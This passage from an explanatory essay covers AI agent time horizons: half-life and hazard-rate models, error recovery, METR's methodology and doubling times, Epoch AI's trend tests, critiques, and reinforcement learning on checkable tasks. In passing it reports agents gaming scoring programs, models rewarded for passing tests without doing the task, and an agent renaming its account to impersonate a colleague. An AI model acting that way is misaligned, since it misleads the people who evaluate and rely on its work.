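Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with the minutes that a person would need, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of them. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a sample:

success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

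Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which serves as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

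The formula also gives the delay between agents succeeding at tasks of a given length half the time and succeeding 99% of the time. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of six doublings. That is about three and a half years at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or under two years at the newer 3.6 months.

By February 2026, Ord had changed position, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis of METR's data was evidence against a constant failure rate. The analysis used a more flexible formula, in which the success rate on a task of length t is e^(−(t ÷ s)^k). The constant s sets the scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on: it is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had improved almost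 entirely through a lower failure rate at all lengths, while k had hardly changed.

Jacob Hilton had suggested another explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. Longer tasks are more likely to contain one especially hard part, and an agent may fail on that part rather than through accumulated small mistakes. In Hilton's model, the chance of success is h ÷ (h + t), where h is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. This formula gives the S-shaped curve that METR fits and predicts a slope of 1 on a suitable scale. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. The table compares the three formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

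| | Constant rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Task length at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which would be 10 to 15 minutes here. This is evidence against a constant rate. The formulas differ most at 99%, where data are scarce. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", so a headline time horizon is a poor guide for work that demands such reliability.

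A falling failure rate doesn't prove that agents become steadier as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. The overall success rate would be 58% at one hour and 36% at four. A single constant failure rate that gave 58% at one hour would give only 12% at four. The overall failure rate seems to fall, although the rate is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any falling-rate curve with k below 1 could arise from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates.

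Zhao then tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and in a long one. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. A second model showed a larger effect. The test used calculations rather than agent tasks, but it shows that p can depend on the length of the task as well as on the step.

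### Adding recovery to the model

The formula's other assumption, that one error ruins everything, is plainly false for the agent that fixed the shop's website. Suppose an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Its chance of a fatal error at each step is then (1 − p) × (1 − r), and the length it completes half the time becomes:

N = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. If it repairs half of its errors, that length rises to 138 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, the length rises to 693, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors.

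An error can do damage before an agent repairs it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. After an error, each further step has a 5% chance of ruining the run. Without repairs, the agent survives 100 steps about 10% of the time. With a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, it survives about 60% of the time. It then repairs five errors in six before they ruin the run, so an agent with 97% step accuracy does about as well as one with 99.5% accuracy that cannot recover.

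Agents have often failed to use the chance to correct their mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had a language model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that after a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never recovered to solve the task.

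An error may also make the next step harder. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent. When it ran on GPT-4, 90.5% of the edits it attempted eventually worked, but after a failed attempt only 57.2% did. Difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, so the failure didn't necessarily cause the whole drop.

At least one family of models has become better at recovering from errors. Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in agents' work with websites and office software, and the agents later corrected about half of them, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) from 65.9%. The newer model also made fewer errors, about 1.0 per run compared with 1.9. Together, these changes cut uncorrected errors per run by about two-thirds, from 1.05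 to 0.35. In the simple model, that would triple the length of task an agent could finish.

This recovery rate doesn't always rise with accuracy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, probably because its remaining errors were harder to spot. The survey argues that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the scaffold and how it catches failures. This is plausible for coding agents, because a failed test exposes an error that the model would otherwise miss. Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear. But the model matters too. GPT-4 and o1 both received error messages, and o1 was far less likely to repeat the action that had caused them.

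### Missing skills or random slips

Some commentators attribute the growth in task length mostly to training data. They treat the time a task takes a person as a rough count of the different skills it requires, and an agent's failure rate as the share of those skills that its training did not cover. If that share falls as a power of the amount of data, much as loss does, and developers increase their data exponentially, task length also grows exponentially.

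Repeated attempts can help check this. An agent that lacks a skill should fail a task every time, while one that slips at random should sometimes succeed on another try. According to figures Zhao cites, an agent's repeated runs on a METR task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% we would expect if the runs were independent. This is good evidence that many failures happen because a task is too hard for that particular agent, as both the data explanation and Hilton's model imply.

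Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Sinha and colleagues gave their models everything they needed to know, and the models still failed as the task grew longer. Switching on reasoning then stopped the same Qwen3 models' earlier mistakes from affecting their later steps, with no new data. If data were the explanation, growth in task length should also slow when growth in relevant data does. Growth in task length hadn't slowed by November 2026, but this is weak evidence against the idea, because software has an unusually large supply of practice tasks that a computer can check. Comparing time horizons with the amount of relevant training data would be a better test, but developers rarely publish those amounts.

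### How quickly a task becomes worth handing over

In the simple model, steady progress can produce a threshold crossing. The error rate in the table below halves with each column.

| Errors per 1,000 steps | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step jobs completed | 2% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| 500-step jobs completed | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 29% | 54% |

A firm that gives agents 100-step jobs once most of those jobs succeed would start when the error rate falls to five per 1,000 steps, even though nothing unusual happened to the error rate at that point. It would hand over longer jobs later, so people with different kinds of work would date the turning point differently.

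However, the change in this model is too slow to explain a turning point within weeks. Each halving of the error rate doubles the task length, so the rise from 13% to 61% would take 14 months at METR's original rate and about seven at the newer one. Under Ord's constant-rate formula, the measured gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 would raise the success rate on tasks as long as GPT-5's time horizon from 50% to only 63%. That may be enough to change one programmer's mind, but many would change theirs in the same month only if they had similar standards or if the models had improved in ways that METR's tasks don't measure.

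The formula also doesn't explain why accuracy rose when it did, since larger models, reasoning, new training methods and better scaffolds could all have reduced the error rate. Knowing the formula didn't settle what to expect, either. Sinha and colleagues note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had made the same two assumptions in a March 2023 talk, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Compounding errors look fatal if accuracy stays at 90%, but much less serious if it is rising to 99.9%. A forecaster would have needed a scaling law for task length to choose between those views in advance. Even in 2025, Sinha and colleagues decided against fitting one to their results, because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

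## Measuring the length of tasks agents complete, and testing for a break in the trend

Nobody has a reliable scaling law for the length of tasks that models can complete, but METR has recorded how that length has grown with each generation. Most benchmarks cover only a few generations, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. METR's time horizon covers models from GPT-2 to those of 2026 on one scale, so researchers can use it to test whether the agents of late 2025 broke with the earlier trend.

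### From timed experts to a time horizon

For the original March 2025 chart, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours.

| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
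| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time.

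Each agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs, and METR now uses six. Some tasks are scored on a scale, such as how much faster a program runs, and the agent succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program instead of doing the task.

METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

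log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

In this equation, t is the task's length in minutes and p is the agent's chance of completing it. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The constant a reflects the agent's ability, and b sets how far the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When p is 0.5, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the length at which b × log₂(t) equals a, or t = 2^(a ÷ b).

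For example, an agent with a = 3.54 and b = 0.6 has a horizon of 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes. Doubling a task's length multiplies the agent's odds of success by 0.55.

| Task length | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 91% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamplings of the tasks and runs. The intervals for single models are wide, but the errors tend to go in the same direction across models. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor raises the trend line without changing its slope, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one horizon.

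Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% for each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

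The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues studied real fixes to METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon could therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

### Doubling times since 2019

In January 2026, METR revised its task suite and expanded it to 228 tasks. The table shows the doubling time of the horizon on the old and new suites, with intervals where METR published them.

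| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster in the series that start later, as one would expect if the trend bent upwards around 2024. But the rows aren't independent evidence, because the models in the last row are also in the two above it. The interval for models since 2023 includes the long-run doubling time of 196 days on the original suite but not on the revised one. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper.

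Growth rates over short periods also depend on a few models. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days for the whole period since the start of 2024 on the original tasks, which is shorter than either of Greenblatt's estimates.

By then the suite had few hard tasks left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the revised suite took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra, who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated in March, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that AI's most famous chart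 might soon be obsolete.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks for METR's November 2026 update. The best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days). This confirms the faster growth but doesn't show a further acceleration during 2026. It isn't good evidence of a slowdown from 89 days either, since the tasks are different.

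### A test of the change in 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 273 days later. On METR's original suite, the older model had a horizon of 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes. A horizon that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(273 ÷ D) over that period. The long-run doubling time of 196 days gives a factor of 2.6 and predicts a horizon of 147 minutes for Opus 4.5, while the 109-day doubling time gives a factor of 5.7 and predicts 318 minutes.

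The table applies both rates to some of the models released in between, again starting from 56 minutes. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Predicted, 196-day rate | Predicted, 109-day rate | Measured (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 67 | 77 | 94 (48 to 165) |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 100 | 159 | 138 (68 to 281) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 268 | 144 | 308 | 173 (81 to 411) |
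| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 147 | 318 | 289 (110 to 1,268) |

Noise alone could explain the result for Opus 4.5, because its interval includes the 147 minutes that the old, slower rate predicts. The starting point is also uncertain, with an interval of 28 to 94 minutes. These intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty about growth, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift both models' results in the same direction. Even so, this one measurement isn't enough to reject the old rate.

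The close match with the faster rate should be expected, because METR calculated the 109-day rate from models released since 2024, including Opus 4.5 and the others in the table. A fair forecast would have used only the models available in February 2025.

If Opus 4.5 was a level jump, it landed about six months ahead of the old trend. Its horizon had doubled 2.37 times since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have taken 464 days at the old rate but took 273. The other models in the table were already ahead of that trend by 20% to 40%, so Opus 4.5 can't account for the whole departure from it. The rise from 173 to 289 minutes in the last five days reflects a difference between two companies' models, not five days of progress.

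Measured on the revised suite, growth did not speed up towards the end of 2025. The horizons are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Opus 4.5, which imply the following doubling times.

| Period | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (February to August 2025) | 126 days | 89 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 (August to November 2025) | 102 days | 188 days |

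On the original tasks, progress was fastest in the autumn, but on the revised tasks it was fastest in the spring and early summer and then slowed almost to the long-run rate. METR's data therefore can't show that capability broke its trend in November. The evidence for fast growth over the full nine months is stronger. Growth from 60 minutes at the old rate would have put Opus 4.5 at 158 minutes on the revised suite, just below its interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

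Later models are a better test of whether this was a level jump or a slope change. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February 2026, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then, the old rate would have taken the horizon from 60 minutes to 3.4 hours. A one-off jump at Opus 4.5, followed by the old rate, would have taken it to 6.9 hours, and a steady doubling time of 109 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have taken it to 9 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That rules out the old rate without a jump but fits either a level jump or a slope change. Cotra warned that the suite could hardly distinguish between models at this level.

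With a single jump and the old growth rate, the horizon would have reached about 19 hours by November 2026, not very far from the measured 27. But comparing two different suites is a poor way to tell a single jump from a change in slope. The newer doubling time of 3.6 months is stronger evidence that the slope changed, because after a single jump the horizon should have gone back to doubling every six or seven months.

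### Epoch AI's test on later models

Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison in April 2026. It tested which curve would have best predicted later models, rather than which best describes the past. One of its four measures was METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale.

Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The statistical method behind it, item response theory, comes from school testing. For a single question, the formula is:

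log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = s × (ability − difficulty)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and s sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula has the same shape as METR's, but the difficulties come from the models' results instead of how long humans take. This lets Epoch AI combine tests that share some models, even if no model took them all. The drawback is that the units have no everyday meaning. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the 20-point difference doesn't show what more a person could do with GPT-5.

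Epoch AI's third measure was a similar index for mathematics, and the fourth came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
- a line that may change slope at a date chosen from the data
- five curves that bend upwards by different amounts, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a particular date

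To compare the curves, Epoch AI set aside all the models released after a certain date, fitted each curve to the rest and measured its error on the models released in the next six months. It then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated the test. A curve that is too flexible can fit past data closely and still do badly on this test. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve did best.

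Three of the four measures showed acceleration. These three were best described by two separate lines, with a jump in level and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On each measure individually, some of the bending curves did about as well as the two lines, and these fits imply different future growth rates. The test is therefore good evidence that the trend accelerated, but it doesn't determine the current rate precisely.

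The winning description also depends on data from reasoning models, which a forecaster in early 2024 didn't have, so they could have drawn only the first of its two lines. The split doesn't isolate a cause, because several other things changed in the same few months, including how much computation models used while answering.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike in the conditions recent training has prepared them for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break. *WeirdML time horizons* converts the scores into hours and finds a doubling time of about five months from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 4.6 in 2026. On this measure, progress may have been fast all along. But the times humans would need for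 the tasks are guesses by language models, and they give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's estimate.

A separate study suggests another break in late 2025. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that its models had improved on a version of the capabilities index about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum comment, fitted much the same points with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's analysis counts against a jump without a steeper slope, but dprkay's fit includes both. Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't easily choose between the two accounts.

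### Problems with measuring difficulty in minutes

Human time is a useful scale only if longer tasks are reliably harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026 that this is barely true for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. They fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, then tested it by predicting success on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. The curve did better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, for which the new horizon estimate sometimes fell outside METR's interval.

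This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a rise from 4 minutes to 15 as a near quadrupling of ability, but it matters less when testing for a break in the trend. Every leading model since early 2025 has had a horizon above 30 minutes, where difficulty again rises roughly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each system's ability without converting difficulty back into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two series almost coincided. METR's points therefore seem to track ability well even where the figures in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

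They caution that difficulty might level off again, or climb more steeply, for tasks longer than a day. METR's straight line would not show either change. The 27-hour figure falls in this little-explored range.

The human times are another weak point. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks in the revised suite, including most of the longest ones. It also leaves failed attempts out of its average times, and people succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, but the average includes only the faster people who succeeded. METR argues that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty.

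At the end of November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors that affect short and long tasks alike cancel out when one model is compared with another.

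An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short. If the true horizon had risen from one hour to 16 hours, but METR's stronger testers did the longest tasks in half the usual time, the chart would show a rise from one hour to eight. That is three doublings instead of four, so METR would overestimate the doubling time by a third. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

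The choice of success rate has little effect on the trend. In the original study the doubling time was 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas much paid work has neither. In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic, yet people use the chart to argue that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR accepts much of the premise. It has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it, and it expects horizons to differ by several factors of ten across all valuable tasks.

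Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend was slower on realistic tasks. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Part of that difference may come from the estimates of how long the problems take people who know the software, which may be too low for the easier problems. Neither check suggests that agents improve more slowly on realistic tasks, although even METR's messier tasks were ones a program could score.

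The November update included some tasks that a program can't score. In one, models had to design tests of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They made some progress on the design task, where Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

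For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) covers a larger body of real work. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

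The investor and author Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this report and a similar one from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly exaggerated. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon expected from the chart is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the most capable models of September 2026, he puts the ratios at 133 and 177.

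The gap is real, but its size depends on the method. Naam's largest ratios compare OpenAI's and Google's results with a horizon estimated by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into hours. The estimate for September is 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's November measurement of up to 27 hours was for 50% success, and its 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter. If that still holds, the measured 80% horizon would be between 4.5 and 7 hours, which is 23 to 34 times the roughly 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies for OpenAI.

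The gap is smaller at 50% success. The 46% success rate on OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. If Naam's figure of 12 minutes for the 80% horizon is also right, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks is more than ten times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Success in real research would then depend less on the length of a task, and more on the kind of task, than it does on METR's tasks.

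Naam also responds to the objection that some tasks people give agents are impossible. Such tasks would lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. Suppose that one task in ten is impossible and that success on the rest depends on length according to Hilton's formula, h ÷ (h + t). The 50% horizon would fall by a fifth and the 80% horizon by half. Benchmark makers can remove impossible tasks, but researchers often learn that a request was impossible only after the agent has failed.

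This evidence doesn't settle how fast agents are improving at real work. In Hilton's formula, the odds of success on tasks of a fixed length are proportional to the horizon. The odds in OpenAI's figures rose from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October, so the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 2.9 in seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. That is faster than METR's long-run rate but slower than its newest one. Naam, who looked at 80% success between June and October, found much slower growth than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they chose harder ones as the models improved, the success rates would understate the progress.

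## What made progress faster after 2024

Progress on METR's and Epoch AI's measures sped up around the time OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024 and other developers began training models to reason before they answer. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. This suggests that training models by reinforcement learning with such checks contributed to the speedup. By late 2026 AI was doing part of the work of AI research, which could also speed up progress.

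### How checkable tasks train a model

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards it for reaching the right result, whatever words it uses on the way. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 47. One round of training goes like this:

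1. The model writes eight attempts. They differ because the software picks each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities. Six attempts add 33 and 20 and answer 53. Two subtract the numbers counted twice and answer 47.
2. A short program compares each answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it would run tests on the model's code.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one.
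4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes slightly more likely to write the two successful attempts and slightly less likely to write the others.
5. The updated model attempts new problems, and the cycle repeats.

The Chinese company DeepSeek sets the size of each adjustment by comparing an attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

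Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. A rare success therefore has a large effect. The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt, so it also rewards useless steps in successful attempts. This mostly averages out over many attempts because useful steps appear more often in successes.

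If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will have at least one success in 81% of groups of 16 attempts, but one that succeeds 0.1% of the time will have one in under 2% of them. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems, which probably helps explain why it achieved so much more in 2024 than in 2022. It also needs a reliable checker, since a model that passes the tests without doing the task gets the full reward.

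### Why longer reasoning helps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, about two operations per parameter. If it has to answer at once, it does no more calculation for a hard question than for an easy one. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a ten-token answer lets it do about a thousand times as much, and the text stores its intermediate results. Reinforcement learning trains the model to use this reasoning well. Attempts in which it checks a result or abandons a bad approach succeed more often, so training makes those habits more common.

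OpenAI published the first prominent results in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024). On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI reported that accuracy improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more compute spent on each answer, but its charts omitted the amounts of compute.

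*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though it was not rewarded for length. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further training stages. R1 scored 79.8%.

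These gains count as jumps in level, but they were much larger in mathematics than in agentic tasks. On METR's original tasks, o1-preview had a time horizon of about 22 minutes. A month later, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, reached about 28 minutes.

### From single answers to whole tasks

Developers train an agent in the same way, treating a whole run as one attempt. The model may read files, make edits and run commands dozens of times before the checker tests the finished program and assigns a single reward. Each attempt takes far longer than an attempt at a mathematics problem, and each task needs a working copy of the software and reliable tests.

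OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 (April 2025) when to use tools as well as how. A month later it introduced codex-1, a version of o3 trained on real programming tasks. A public experiment better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In July 2025 the Agentica project and the company Together AI released DeepSWE, which they made by training the open model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software problems with reinforcement learning alone. This raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%.

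Reinforcement learning probably also makes models better at recovering from mistakes. The model has to continue from its own errors, rather than from text that people wrote as in pretraining, and it gets a reward only if it overcomes them.

### The ideas were public by 2022

Every main ingredient of o1 had appeared in print by the end of 2022. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a model write 100 solutions to each school maths problem. A second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. The method improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Google's PaLM eight examples with the working written out. This raised its accuracy on the same kind of problem from 18% to 57%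 without extra training.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned a model's written reasoning into training data. The model wrote out its reasoning for many questions, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers and fine-tuned the model on it. Where the model had failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Then they repeated the process. A model with 6 billion parameters rose from 60% to 72.5% on a test of common sense, nearly matching a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. Zelikman and colleagues noted that the procedure approximates reinforcement learning. Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers, and cut the error rate on school maths problems from 16.8% to 12.7%.

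Some people expected a large gain from giving models more time to think. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that played much better when given time to think, joined OpenAI in July 2023 to make such methods general. He suggested that, if this worked, it might produce models a thousand times better than GPT-4. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* that models could improve greatly by thinking for millions of tokens instead of hundreds.

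Other doubters also had evidence. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that asking GPT-4 to review its maths answers lowered its accuracy from 95.5% to 91.5%. In August 2024, five weeks before o1-preview, Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open-ended domain, because good rewards were hard to obtain, though he thought it possible in principle. Even the believers often expected a more elaborate method. DeepSeek's team tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible solutions, and gave up on both.

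A specialist could have foreseen the direction of progress, but its timing and size were much harder to predict. The published gains of 2022 came from small models or easy problems, and no public curve showed how reinforcement learning affected scores on hard ones. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the o3 results OpenAI previewed in December 2024 were well beyond what people had anticipated. The version released the following April fell short of the excitement. DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores about four months after o1-preview appeared, which suggests that competent laboratories already had most of the necessary knowledge.

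### A one-time catch-up or a lasting change

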